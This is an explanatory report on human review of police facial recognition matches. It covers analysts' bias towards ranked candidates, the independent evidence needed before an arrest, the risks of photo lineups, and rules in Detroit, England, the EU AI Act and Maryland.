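A candidate list can influence an analyst even if the software gives no verdict. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) secretly shuffled the results of real fingerprint searches to separate the effect of a print's position from that of its resemblance, and found that examiners were biased towards the top of the list. Examiners also spent longer on whichever print was at the top, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. The examiners were trained and doing their usual kind of work, so this is stronger evidence about professionals than most of the face experiments provide.

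Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka, the psychologists who ran those simulated searches, tested whether faces would produce the same result. They asked 149 people to act as facial examiners in two mock searches. Each search paired a surveillance picture of a real suspect with three presumably innocent candidates. In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84.

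People thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the suspect. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated his resemblance 4.21 on average, compared with 3.58 for the candidate who scored 90 and 3.20 for the one who scored 84. But the scores made no difference when people had to say who had committed the crime. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, about a third chose each candidate.

In the other search, the researchers gave the candidates random biographies instead of scores. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime happened, which gave him a perfect alibi, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the convictions and 26% chose the man who had been in prison.

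Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" but missed the dates. That is plausible, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had just read. Participants this inattentive may not behave like analysts. But the candidates did not look much like the suspects, and closer lookalikes should leave more room for bias.

The experiment suggests that hiding criminal records is more urgent than hiding scores, but it can't establish this. The faces were all White in the search with scores and all Black in the search with biographies, and most participants were White. People generally find it harder to identify faces of another race, which could have made participants rely more on the biographies. Neither search included the real offender, so the results don't show how often a score would have helped people find him.

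### Are trained police analysts less easily swayed?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly for faces. In September 2025, Curley and colleagues knew of no research on bias among face recognition experts, and Stewart and Kukucka listed such bias as a question for future work. The newer experiments on influence described here used members of the public, as the older ones did.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They also cite what they call the only study to compare how easily forensic experts and novices are swayed. It found that misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected students.

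However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on people who receive AI advice in other kinds of work. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Those four had all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, while many of the nine had used paid online workers with little reason to take care. Analysts who know that their decision could send somebody to jail may also be more careful than volunteers. If so, the face experiments are a poor guide to how often analysts defer to software, though they still show that it can happen.

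Training has a mixed record of improving accuracy. Curley and colleagues cite a review of 12 studies in which trained facial reviewers were no more accurate overall than comparison groups, and were less accurate in half the studies. More specific instruction may work better, since Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which novices improved after learning to concentrate on particular facial features. Feedback also helps, according to research cited by White and colleagues, so an analyst who never learns which leads were wrong can practise for years without improving.

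Many people who run police searches have no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Choosing people for their ability may work better than training whoever is available, but a force can't rely on the title "super recogniser". Robertson and colleagues tested four super recognisers from the Metropolitan Police, and as a group they did better than police trainees and students. But each of the four scored lower than at least one person in the comparison groups. Bate and colleagues tested 30 police officers who had already passed a screening, and only three were consistently better than average across three hard face-matching tests. Curley and colleagues report both results in their review of earlier research.

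Nobody reportedly consulted Thames Valley's 40 super recognisers before Alvi Choudhury's arrest. They might have rejected the match or accepted it, depending on who looked at it and how the force had selected them.

Exceptional ability may not protect against bias either. In their own experiment, Curley and colleagues measured each participant's memory for faces and found that people with better scores were swayed just as much. But only one participant scored high enough to count as a super recogniser, so the result is weak evidence about the people police forces recruit.

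### Combining judgements and hiding scores

If individual checkers are unreliable, a force can combine the judgments of several. Suppose three analysts separately rate a pair of faces from −3 (certainly different) to +3 (certainly the same), and give +1, −2 and −1. The average is about −0.7, so the force rejects the candidate, although the first analyst alone would have accepted him. Unlike asking each analyst to sign off on a match, averaging their ratings takes account of how sure each one is.

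Merino and colleagues cite several studies in which combined judgements were significantly more accurate than individual ones. In one of the best-known experiments of this kind, Phillips and colleagues (2018) compared examiners, super recognisers, untrained people and algorithms. Howard and colleagues cite that experiment's results as evidence that accuracy improves when examiners and software judge separately and a third party combines the answers. But Merino and colleagues found no sign that anyone does this in real investigations.

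Police would need to adapt the averaging method before including the software's scores. Nearly every candidate on a list already has a high score, so adding that score to the average would push most decisions towards "same person". Averaging only the analysts' ratings would avoid this.

The analysts also need to rate the faces before they talk to each other. In experiments by Dowsett and Burton, pairs did better than people working alone, mostly because the weaker partner learned from the stronger one or deferred to them. But Howard and colleagues note that the pairs did no better than their better member, or fell short of what two people with independent errors should achieve. Discussion may therefore be more useful for training than as a safeguard.

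Stewart and Kukucka recommend shuffling candidate lists and removing the scores, as some fingerprint examiners have proposed, and also hiding the biographical details. They suggest adding decoys, such as the faces of people who died before the crime. If an analyst picked a decoy, the choice would be recognized as an error rather than mistaken for a lead.

These proposals are reasonable given the experiments, but researchers have not shown how much the changes would reduce errors in police searches. The passport officers in the 2015 test worked from shuffled lists and still got more than half of them wrong. Hiding the ranking may stop it from misleading an analyst, but does not make the faces easier to compare.

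Hiding the software's verdict can also take away useful help. In one experiment in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people who saw verdicts based on a real system's scores were more accurate than people working unaided. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reports that software can help people notice mismatches when these are rare, but can also bias them. A force could keep some of this benefit by showing analysts the scores after they record a decision, an option that Stewart and Kukucka also describe.

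The rarity of mismatches could be a particular problem for second analysts. White and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people checking photo identity cards missed more mismatches when only 10% of the cards were wrong. A second analyst who sees only matches approved by a good colleague will also see few mismatches. Mixing in rejected candidates, as the FBI did with fingerprints, should keep the second analyst alert and hide the first analyst's verdict.

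### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments followed a search from operator to analyst to investigating officer in a working police force. Those with passport staff and government examiners came closest, but the participants compared faces without having to decide whether to investigate or arrest anyone. The experiments therefore can't show whether a careful analyst makes the officer more careful too, or whether the officer relaxes because somebody has already checked.

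A force could partly answer this by slipping test cases with known answers into its analysts' normal work, as White and colleagues suggest for passport offices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong acceptances from 19% to 25%, the force would need its analysts to judge about 750 lookalikes with a colleague's verdict visible and another 750 with it hidden. Detroit's examiners run so few searches that they would notice the extra cases, but British forces could easily mix them into their searches of the national database.

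## What must an investigator add before an arrest?

Before making an arrest, the investigating officer needs evidence that links the candidate to the offence and does not come from the face search. The officer can check for this by setting aside the search, along with everything that followed only because two faces looked alike, and asking what still connects the candidate to the offence. If nothing does, the officer still has only a lead.

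During the unrest after George Floyd's murder, a man carried a television out of a clinic in Saint Paul, Minnesota. An analyst ran a screenshot of him through face recognition software, looked through 20 booking photographs and suggested Gerald Archambault as a possible match. In 2024, Judge Andrew Gordon excluded the match because the process did not reliably produce accurate results, according to his order, which the ACLU attached to a brief in another case in 2026. But he ruled that the prosecution could continue because police also had an independent tip naming Archambault.

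### Setting the face search aside

Good corroboration comes from a source other than the resemblance and would be surprising to find if the person were innocent. An address comes from a separate source, but it may not be surprising. If the gallery holds mostly local arrest photographs, many of the wrong candidates will also live near the shop, so living two streets away is weak evidence of guilt. Living hundreds of miles away, as Dillon did, is much stronger evidence against a match.

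Phone data can be more precise. A record that puts the candidate's phone beside the shop within minutes of the theft would be strong evidence, unless he had another reason to be there, such as a job next door. A phone that was across town counts in his favour, though he could have left it with a friend. American police generally need a warrant for a person's past phone locations, and a face match alone may not justify one. An officer may therefore have to begin with simpler checks, such as ringing the candidate's employer.

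A physical description helps most when it includes details the picture doesn't show. Suppose a shopkeeper describes a white man of about 30 with a beard. The candidate will probably fit, because the analyst has already rejected people who don't. The thief's height, voice or forearm tattoo would test the match better.

An alibi is only useful if somebody checks it, and an officer who already believes the match can explain away almost any evidence against it. A casino's system mistook Jason Killinger for a banned man. His driving licence had a different name from the banned man's, but the arresting officer suggested that an employee of the state's licensing department might have conspired to give it to him, Biometric Update reports. Officers can make it harder to explain evidence away by writing down, before they check, what result would clear the person.

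Someone who knows the candidate well can provide strong evidence of identity. The officer should show this person the footage and ask who it is, without mentioning the search or suggesting a name, as "Is this John Smith?" would. Even a reliable recognition establishes only who is in the picture, which was never in doubt in Nick's case.

A second look at the same two photographs adds no independent evidence, however senior the person looking. A different photograph of the candidate is slightly better, because it can reveal that the resemblance depended on one angle or haircut. In Middleburg Heights, Ohio, police compared the results of a face search with a licence photograph of a suspected shoplifter. They arrested him after he returned to the same shop in the same clothes, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. The clothes were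 better corroboration than the licence photograph because the face search had not used them to select him.

### How a photo lineup can repeat the software's mistake

A photo lineup can fail the test, even though the witness saw the offender and has never used the software. Suppose the thief in the shop case isn't in the gallery. The software returns the people who look most like him, and an analyst approves one of them. An officer then puts this innocent candidate's photograph in a lineup with five *fillers*, people who police know did not commit the crime. If the officer chooses fillers who look like the candidate, the candidate will usually look more like the thief than any of the fillers does.

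Say that the candidate shares eight of the thief's ten most noticeable features, and that each filler shares eight of the candidate's ten. If the differences fall at random, the number of features that all three have in common is about

8 × 0.8 = 6.4.

A filler may match the thief on another feature by luck, but the candidate will still tend to look most like him. A shopkeeper who assumes the thief is in the set will look for the best fit and pick the candidate. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the shopkeeper may be sincerely certain.

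The ACLU (2024), supporting Woodruff's lawsuit, called an identification based solely on a face search "inherently suggestive". A rough calculation shows how much that could reduce the value of a lineup. It starts with the 383 right and 110 wrong leads that one analyst approved in the earlier table. It assumes that witnesses pick the offender 60% of the time when he is in the lineup, and pick somebody else 60% of the time when he isn't. If those mistaken picks were spread evenly over six photographs, 10% of witnesses would pick the innocent suspect. If two-thirds of the mistaken picks fell on him, as the software's lookalike, 40% of witnesses would pick him. For comparison, the last row replaces the lineup with phone records that place 60% of offenders and 1% of wrong candidates at the scene.

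| Evidence added | Right candidates left | Wrong candidates left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 383 | 110 | 78% |
| Lineup, if an innocent suspect looks no more like the offender than the fillers do | 230 | 11 | 95% |
| Lineup, if an innocent suspect is the software's lookalike | 230 | 44 | 84% |
| Phone records | 230 | 1 | over 99% |

These rates are invented, and real ones would vary with the witness and the pictures. An officer could read the third row as if it were the second and believe that about one in 20 of the people his witnesses pick is innocent, when the figure is nearer one in six.

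Police can rightly reply that a properly run lineup is ordinary practice and that every suspect is in one for some reason. The witness may remember things that a still image doesn't show. The lineup may also save an innocent person from arrest if the witness picks a filler or nobody. Courts accept lineups too, and Woodruff lost her lawsuit after the victim had picked her photograph, according to Ed White in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*.

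A lineup identification is weaker evidence against a man whom the software chose for his face than against one whom police suspected because the stolen phone was in his flat. The software may have chosen an innocent lookalike, and the witness may pick him because of the same resemblance. This problem also arises when police find a suspect from an artist's sketch or a wanted poster, but a search of millions of faces will usually find a closer lookalike.

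A blind administrator, an officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect, can't knowingly steer the witness towards it. In St Louis, police put Christopher Gatlin in a photo lineup after a face search returned him as a match. The victim had a brain injury and had repeatedly said that he could not remember his attackers. He leaned towards another man, then wavered. An officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing, and he settled on Gatlin. A judge threw out the identification in 2024, after the defence obtained the body camera recording, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. By then Gatlin had spent about 17 months in jail.

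An administrator who didn't know which man was the suspect could hardly have steered the victim towards Gatlin. But Gatlin would still have been in the lineup because he looked like the man in the footage, and the victim would still have had almost no memory to compare him with.

### What Detroit agreed to in 2024

Under the settlement with Robert Williams, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Detroit police may not arrest someone or request a warrant based on a face search alone, or on a face search combined with a lineup. They also need other independent, reliable evidence. The city's directive lists phone data, eyewitness testimony, a timeline of events and DNA as examples.

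Detroit also requires a supervisor to make sure, before officers hold a photo lineup, that reliable, independent evidence already points to the suspect. A face search doesn't count. In Woodruff's case, the lineup supplied the missing evidence, but under the new rule police would have needed other evidence before showing her photograph to anybody.

Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a lineup, a rule that would have excluded the security consultant who picked out Robert Williams. The witness must first describe the incident again, so that officers can tell whether the witness still remembers it. An administrator who doesn't know who the suspect is then shows at least six photographs one at a time, which makes it harder for the witness to compare the faces and choose the closest match. Officers must not mention that they used facial recognition, and they must normally record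 the procedure on video.

The lineup also must not contain a picture derived from facial recognition, so officers need another photograph of the candidate. This is a modest safeguard. In Williams's case, a witness might have found his current licence photograph less convincing than the expired one. Detroit tells officers to choose fillers who match the witness's description but are not near-doubles of the suspect, and this rules out other faces the search returned. The rule makes sense when the suspect is guilty, because a witness could easily confuse him with a double, but it leaves an innocent suspect as the only person in the lineup whom the software picked for looking like the offender.

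Neither directive defines "independent". Two commanders must sign a form before an arrest, and the form has a box for "Witness Statements". An investigator could tick that box for the statement a witness gave while choosing the candidate from a lineup. That would break the rule, but a commander who looked only at the ticked box would not notice.

The settlement also required the police department's own Civil Rights Division to audit, within 180 days, every case in which a face search produced a lead and police then made an arrest or obtained a warrant. The audit uses a log of searches that begins in February 2017 and covers arrests up to August 2023. For each case, the auditors must establish whether police used a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If they find an arrest that rested only on a lead, or on a lead and a lineup, the department must tell the prosecutor. The audit clause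 does not require the department to tell the person arrested or to publish the results.

The city did not admit liability, and Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Williams and the ACLU got only part of what they had hoped for. Still, the rules go further than a warning on a lead sheet, because an officer who breaks the facial recognition directive commits major misconduct, and the stated remedy is dismissal.

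### English rules on identification

In England and Wales, police can arrest someone if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that person and the arrest is necessary. A face match may help to provide those grounds, but proving identity in court requires more. The main police rules on identification are in Code D, a code of practice under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, and deal mainly with eyewitnesses and with people who recognise somebody they already know. A database match fits neither category, because no eyewitness made it and the analyst has usually never met the candidate.

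What police may show an eyewitness depends on whether they have a "known" suspect, meaning they have enough information to justify arresting a particular person. If they don't, they may show the witness photographs, at least 12 at a time. If they do and the suspect is available, they may not simply show the witness his custody picture. When he disputes an identification, they must normally hold a formal procedure, usually a set of video clips showing him and at least eight other people. An officer of at least inspector rank who isn't involved in the investigation takes charge of the procedure.

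Police must also record the witness's first description of the offender before any of these steps. In a case like Trevis Williams's, that record would have made the difference in height hard to overlook. But Code D does not require independent evidence before a lineup, as Detroit does. The code also calls for the other people in the lineup to resemble the suspect, so an innocent man whom the software found can still look more like the offender than anyone else there.

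Code D has separate rules for showing footage to someone who wasn't at the scene but may recognise the person in it, such as a local police officer. Viewers should watch separately, and police should record whether anyone had already given them a suspect's name. A constable who says "that's him" after reading the search result therefore gives much weaker evidence than one who names the man unprompted. If the case reaches a jury and depends mainly on a disputed identification, the judge must warn the jurors that honest witnesses can be mistaken, and must stop the case if the identification is poor and nothing else supports it.

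### What the judge needs to know

American judges usually see a lead when police apply for a warrant, and they can weigh only what the officer has disclosed. In the Kentucky case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, the detective wrote that he had found a booking photograph using "investigative tools" but did not mention that one of them was facial recognition. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled in 2026 that the US Constitution does not let a detective delegate the assessment of probable cause to AI, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. The ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not decide who was right, because the judge had to assume at that stage that Osorio's allegations were true.

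Osorio's claim survived and Woodruff's failed, and one important difference is that a witness had picked Woodruff from a lineup. Police therefore have a legal reason to hold a lineup even when it adds little real evidence.

*State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland, shows how an officer can weaken a promising case by hiding the face search. Judge Deena Calabrese (2025) describes how street cameras filmed a man shooting the victim and running towards an apartment building. Six days later, detectives watching the building saw a man with similar clothes, build, hair and walk go to a nearby shop. They sent stills from the shop to a regional intelligence centre, which ran a face search and suggested Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives learned that he was on parole and, they said, registered at Apartment 1 in the same building.

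That address was useful corroboration because police were watching the building before they had his name, but it mainly confirmed that Tolbert was the man in the shop. The claim that the man in the shop was the killer still depended on the clothes, build, hair, walk and building. Tolbert also disputed the parole address, and his lawyers argued that the cameras showed the suspect going in and out of a different building on the night of the shooting.

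The judge could have weighed all this, but the detective did not tell her about the face search. He wrote that police had "received an identification" through the intelligence centre, wording that gives a judge no reason to ask about a search or its reliability. The centre had called Tolbert only a "likely match", and the ACLU says that the search returned at least eight candidate photographs. In Williams's lawsuit, the ACLU cited an estimate by Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time.

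Tolbert's lawyers asked the trial court to exclude what police had found in the apartment, including a gun. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Franks v. Delaware*, a defendant must show that the officer made a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and a misleading omission can count. The court then removes the false material and asks whether the rest of the application would still justify the warrant. This resembles the test of independence, except that the court applies it after police have searched the home.

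The trial judge compared the intelligence centre to an anonymous informant and excluded the evidence in January 2025. In September an appeal court reversed that decision but did not approve the warrant. It sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether the detective's statements were deliberately or recklessly false, or whether the application could stand without them. The trial court excluded the evidence again, and the state's second appeal was still undecided when the ACLU and three other groups filed a brief in April 2026.

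The groups argue that without the supposed identification, nothing in the application connected the suspect to Apartment 1 rather than to another flat in the building. The state answers that police had seen him use a front door that leads only to Apartment 1. That fact was in a police report, but the detective left it out of the application. If the detective had included it and described the face search honestly, the judge could have considered a much stronger case.

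The warning on the search report, generated by Clearview AI's software, may have encouraged him to say less. It stated that the results were not for use as evidence in court or in "any court filing". Telling a judge about a match is different from relying on it as proof, but a cautious officer could take the warning as an instruction to keep the search out of a warrant application. Detroit avoids this confusion by requiring officers to attach the lead report, with its warnings, to the warrant request.

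Supervisors and prosecutors also need this information. A prosecutor who receives only a name and a positive lineup identification can't tell that both came from the same resemblance. In Killinger's case, a lawyer in the city prosecutor's office knew about the casino's match, could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man, and sent the case to a detective, who found the mistake. Robert Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective's omissions misled the magistrate, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

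### What the defence needs to know

A defendant has the strongest reason to look for mistakes, but can't challenge a search that nobody has mentioned. Tolbert's lawyers could challenge the warrant because the prosecutor eventually gave them the results. Even when a search is disclosed, the records may be missing. In the Minnesota case, the analyst did not keep her search results, so Archambault's lawyers could not see the other 19 photographs or find out how she had rejected them.

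In *State v. Arteaga*, New Jersey police obtained a possible match from the New York Police Department, and witnesses then picked Francisco Arteaga from photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the search, including the software's error rates, any edits to the probe image and the other candidates. The trial judge refused, but in 2023 a state appeal court ordered disclosure, relying on the constitutional rule that prosecutors must hand over evidence that could help the defence. The court did not decide whether the match was right.

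The dispute over disclosure has since reached the New Jersey Supreme Court in another case, *State v. Miles*, in which the ACLU has also filed a brief. Disclosure matters even when prosecutors promise not to mention the match at trial, because the jury may then hear only from an eyewitness who confidently identifies the defendant. The defence needs the candidate list to show that the software selected the defendant's face before the witness did.

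## What does the law require?

Laws on police facial recognition searches contain three kinds of rules. Some rules specify who must check a match, some forbid police from acting on a match alone, and some require police to record or disclose the search. The shop case shows what each kind of rule would still allow.

| Rule | What it prevents | What an officer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained people must confirm a match | Acting on one person's comparison | Arrest the man because both agreed |
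| A match can't justify an arrest by itself | Arresting with no other evidence | Run the search, compare the faces and gather the other evidence alone |
| Police must record and disclose the search | Hiding the search from a court or regulator | Either of the above, if the officer writes it down |

A ban on acting on a match alone requires police to have other evidence, but it doesn't require them to divide the work. One sergeant could pick the still, run the search, choose a face, check the suspect's phone records and arrest him without breaking the ban.

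The strength of a law against relying solely on a facial recognition match also depends on what counts as other evidence. Detroit police had a lineup identification as well as a match when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, so such a law would not have prevented the arrest.

### The EU's two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its strictest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems. These include remote biometric identification, the legal term that covers police face searches. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody using such a system may act or make a decision based on its identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

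"Action or decision" covers much more than an arrest. In the shop case, two people would probably have to confirm the match before the investigating officer looked up the candidate's employer. These checks would help protect innocent lookalikes, but may also make the officer more confident in a mistaken match that passes both.

However, the two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act. The exemption has to come from the law, so a police force can't exempt itself because it is short of analysts. But a national parliament could exempt every police facial recognition search in the country, and the article sets no test for what is disproportionate.

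There is a reasonable case for exempting emergencies from the second check. If police are looking for a kidnapper at three in the morning, someone could die while they wait for a second trained analyst. The exemption would not extend to less urgent cases such as a stolen phone, and the second check would still have to follow as soon as possible.

### What "separately" leaves open

The article doesn't define "separately". It could mean only that two people each look at the match and record a decision, or it could require blind verification. Blind verification should let fewer lookalikes through, but the earlier estimates of how many fewer differ widely.

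According to Mishcon de Reya, one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, states that the two people may come from the same organisation and may include the person operating the system. So the operator can run the search, see the ranking and scores, choose a face and still count as the first checker. The investigating officer could apparently be the second, if properly trained. The recital also states that the requirement should not impose an unnecessary burden, which a force could use as an argument against blind checking.

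Like Detroit's directive, the phrase "at least two" doesn't expressly stop a force from asking a third person if the second rejects the match. A force could also argue that its software only returns a list of candidates, so there is no "identification" until an analyst picks one. On that view, either two people besides the analyst would have to check the choice, or the rule wouldn't apply at all. The recital suggests a simpler reading, because it lets the person who uses the system be one of the two.

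The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to issue guidelines on applying this article and could use them to settle some of these questions. It would be useful for the Commission to tell police forces to keep the first checker's verdict from the second checker and to treat a refusal as final.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation using a high-risk system to follow the system's instructions and assign human oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority and support. A police force covered by the article would still be free to decide how to use its own staff to do this. The article doesn't require a central unit or forbid the analyst's line manager from being the officer who wants the arrest.

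### Searches after the event

Article 26 also covers searches of recorded images. Under the May 2026 wording, police who use face recognition in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime must request authorisation from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can make the request up to 48 hours after using the system. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to that use.

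Police don't need this authorisation for the *initial* identification of a potential suspect, provided that they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Most of the searches described so far are of this kind. For example, police wouldn't need authorisation to identify a man filmed taking a phone. They probably would need it if they later searched a month of railway station footage for his face to find out where he went.

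Authorisation wouldn't necessarily catch a mistaken match. The judge considers whether the search is justified, and a justified search can still return the wrong man. A judge asked to authorise the railway search might notice that police had little evidence against him, but wouldn't be expected to compare the two faces.

Two other rules also cover the initial search. Police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, solely on the system's output. They must also document each use in the police file and show that record to regulators on request, except for sensitive operational data. Forces must report each year on their use of these systems and normally keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

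It is unclear whether an analyst's approval stops a decision from being based "solely" on the output. A force could say that it relied on the analyst's judgement as well as the software. That would make the ban almost useless where national law had removed the two-person rule, because one officer could glance at the top candidate, agree that it was a match and make the arrest. The better interpretation is that the decision must also rest on something besides the resemblance, but the paragraph doesn't state this explicitly.

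The documentation rule also falls short because it gives regulators access to the record but doesn't give the accused person a copy. A defendant would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on criminal procedure, to obtain the candidate list. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Police arrested Robert Dillon nine months after the search that named him, and Robert Williams ten months after the one that named him.

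Campaigners disagree about how good a model the Act is. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, warned Britain against copying the Act and called its safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The exemptions for police support that criticism, but the Act lets each country pass stricter laws on searches of recorded images, including laws that require blind checking.

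### When the EU rules will apply

None of these duties binds police yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, until 2 December 2027.

Many forces may have longer to comply. If a system is already in use when the rules begin to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A force that installs face recognition software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore have another two years and eight months before the two-person rule applied.

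This could discourage improvements. A new version of the algorithm might return fewer wrong faces, but if it counted as a significant change in design, the force would have to meet all the new duties immediately. An administrator short of trained checkers might prefer to keep the old software until 2030.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations that use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The EU's legislators made the change because they thought the stronger duty was too burdensome, especially for small companies. The two people who check a match will still need training, but only once the postponed rules apply.

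### Maryland's law

Maryland has had binding rules on police facial recognition since October 2024. The Maryland General Assembly's act, *Criminal Procedure* (2024), contains all three kinds of rule, and several of these rules would have affected the cases described earlier.

Under Maryland's act, a trained person must "independently" verify a result before police use it for any purpose in a criminal investigation. The act doesn't define "independently". If it means independently of the software, operators could verify their own searches, since everyone authorised to use the technology has to take the training. It could also mean independently of the operator, which would require two people. The second interpretation seems more natural, because operators are hardly independent of searches they have just run. The legislators could have avoided the doubt by writing "another individual".

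The act requires each police agency that uses the technology to put one employee in charge of it, audit its own compliance every year and follow a model policy from the state police. It doesn't create a central unit or require the verifier to work without seeing the operator's verdict, the similarity score or the candidate's criminal record.

The act requires annual training, but it gave the state until 30 June 2026 to develop the course, almost 21 months after the rest of the act took effect. Until the course was ready, a force could have found it hard to show that its verifiers had the required training. The state also had to look into proficiency tests, which measure how well people do the work, but it didn't have to adopt one.

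Maryland is stricter than the EU about supporting evidence. A face search can help establish probable cause for a warrant only if "additional, independently obtained evidence" supports it. An analyst's agreement shouldn't be enough, because a second look at the same two photographs would be hard to call independently obtained.

The act also requires that this other evidence itself be evidence "establishing probable cause or a positive identification". A defence lawyer could argue that police therefore need enough evidence for the warrant without the match, which would be the same as the earlier test of setting the face search aside. A prosecutor could answer that the evidence and the match only have to be sufficient together, since otherwise there would be little point in letting a judge consider the match.

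Photo lineups remain a problem in Maryland because nothing in the act clearly prevents police from counting one as the independent evidence. Detroit's settlement does prevent this. Maryland sensibly forbids police to tell a witness before a lineup that face recognition identified a suspect, as a detective did with the security consultant who picked Robert Williams. But that rule also suggests that legislators expected police to hold lineups after face searches.

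The act also allows searches only for listed crimes, such as violent offences, human trafficking, stalking and hate crimes, or where there is a substantial and continuing threat to public safety. The phone theft in the shop case would normally fall outside the list, as would the watch theft in Detroit. Police may not search with a sketch or use the technology to identify people in real time. These limits prevent some mistakes by reducing the number of searches.

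If police break the rules on searching, the prosecution generally can't use the result or any evidence derived from it. This gives officers a strong reason to comply, because one forbidden search could ruin a case. The consequence of skipping verification is less clear. The ban covers a result "generated" in violation of the section, and a prosecutor could argue that the software generated the result lawfully, even if no one checked it afterwards.

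Prosecutors must disclose whether police used facial recognition, which systems and databases they searched, and all results that led to further investigation. Under this rule, Robert Dillon's lawyers would have learned about the search, but perhaps not about the other candidates. If police investigated only one of 20 faces, the other 19 led to no further investigation, so prosecutors might not have to disclose them. The rule doesn't mention similarity scores, edits to the probe image or the verifier's reasons.

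Someone who thinks a Maryland force is ignoring the act can sue to make it comply. The public defender, whose office represents people who can't afford a lawyer, can also ask for the force's audits. A defence lawyer who suspects that nobody is verifying results can therefore look for a pattern beyond one client's case.

### England and Wales: legislation still to come

No comprehensive law governs police face searches in England and Wales. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* describes the current legal basis as a "patchwork" of common law, data protection and human rights legislation. Policy and guidance set out the two checks that police are supposed to make of each match.

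The government asked for views on a new law between December 2025 and February 2026. It received 13,845 submissions, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. In May 2026 the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned legislation, included the new rules in a Police Reform Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*.

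The Home Office's response that November, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), promised a statute with specific powers and obligations for those authorised to use the technology. An independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing regulators. The government also plans a statutory code of practice with detailed rules for all forces.

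So far, the government's public promises are firmer about the software than about the people who check its matches. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the response, commits the government to independently testing the technology for bias by age, sex or race. It doesn't mention testing the people who compare the faces, or how many of them must agree. The only remark about a human decision comes from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomed live facial recognition with "a real police officer making the final decision". An officer who receives an alert can make that final decision without anyone else having looked at the match.

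According to the announcement, police will also have access from 2027 to a new algorithm for retrospective searches. The Home Office calls the algorithm highly accurate and without bias. It should return fewer wrong faces, but analysts will still have to reject those it does return.

Many responses to the consultation concern whether and when police should use the technology. Respondents often wanted its use to be exceptional, and asked for "clear limits and structured decision-making", Biometric Update reports. "Structured decision-making" could include dividing the work, but it could just as well mean a form that one officer fills in before a search. The government replied that the law would require police to justify using the technology according to specific criteria. This justification, like a judge's authorisation under the EU Act, comes before anyone knows which faces the software will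 return.

A coalition of 12 campaign groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, addressed wrong matches more directly. Computer Weekly reports that they want retrospective searches to use only lawfully obtained, up-to-date pictures of the person sought, and no police sketches. Up-to-date pictures might have helped Robert Williams, whom the software matched to an expired driving licence. The groups also want a framework that mirrors those of Britain's "democratic counterparts", which conflicts with Statewatch's warning about the EU.

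The regulators have concentrated on oversight. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO, the data protection regulator, supports responsible police use with effective safeguards and wants data protection law to remain central. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked for powers to audit and inspect forces. A regulator with those powers could test analysts' accuracy, or find out how often a second checker disagrees with the first, without Parliament having to specify the method.

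Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plans but said they lacked detail. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, Webster asked which safeguards would be in the act itself and which in the code. The bill had not yet gone before Parliament.

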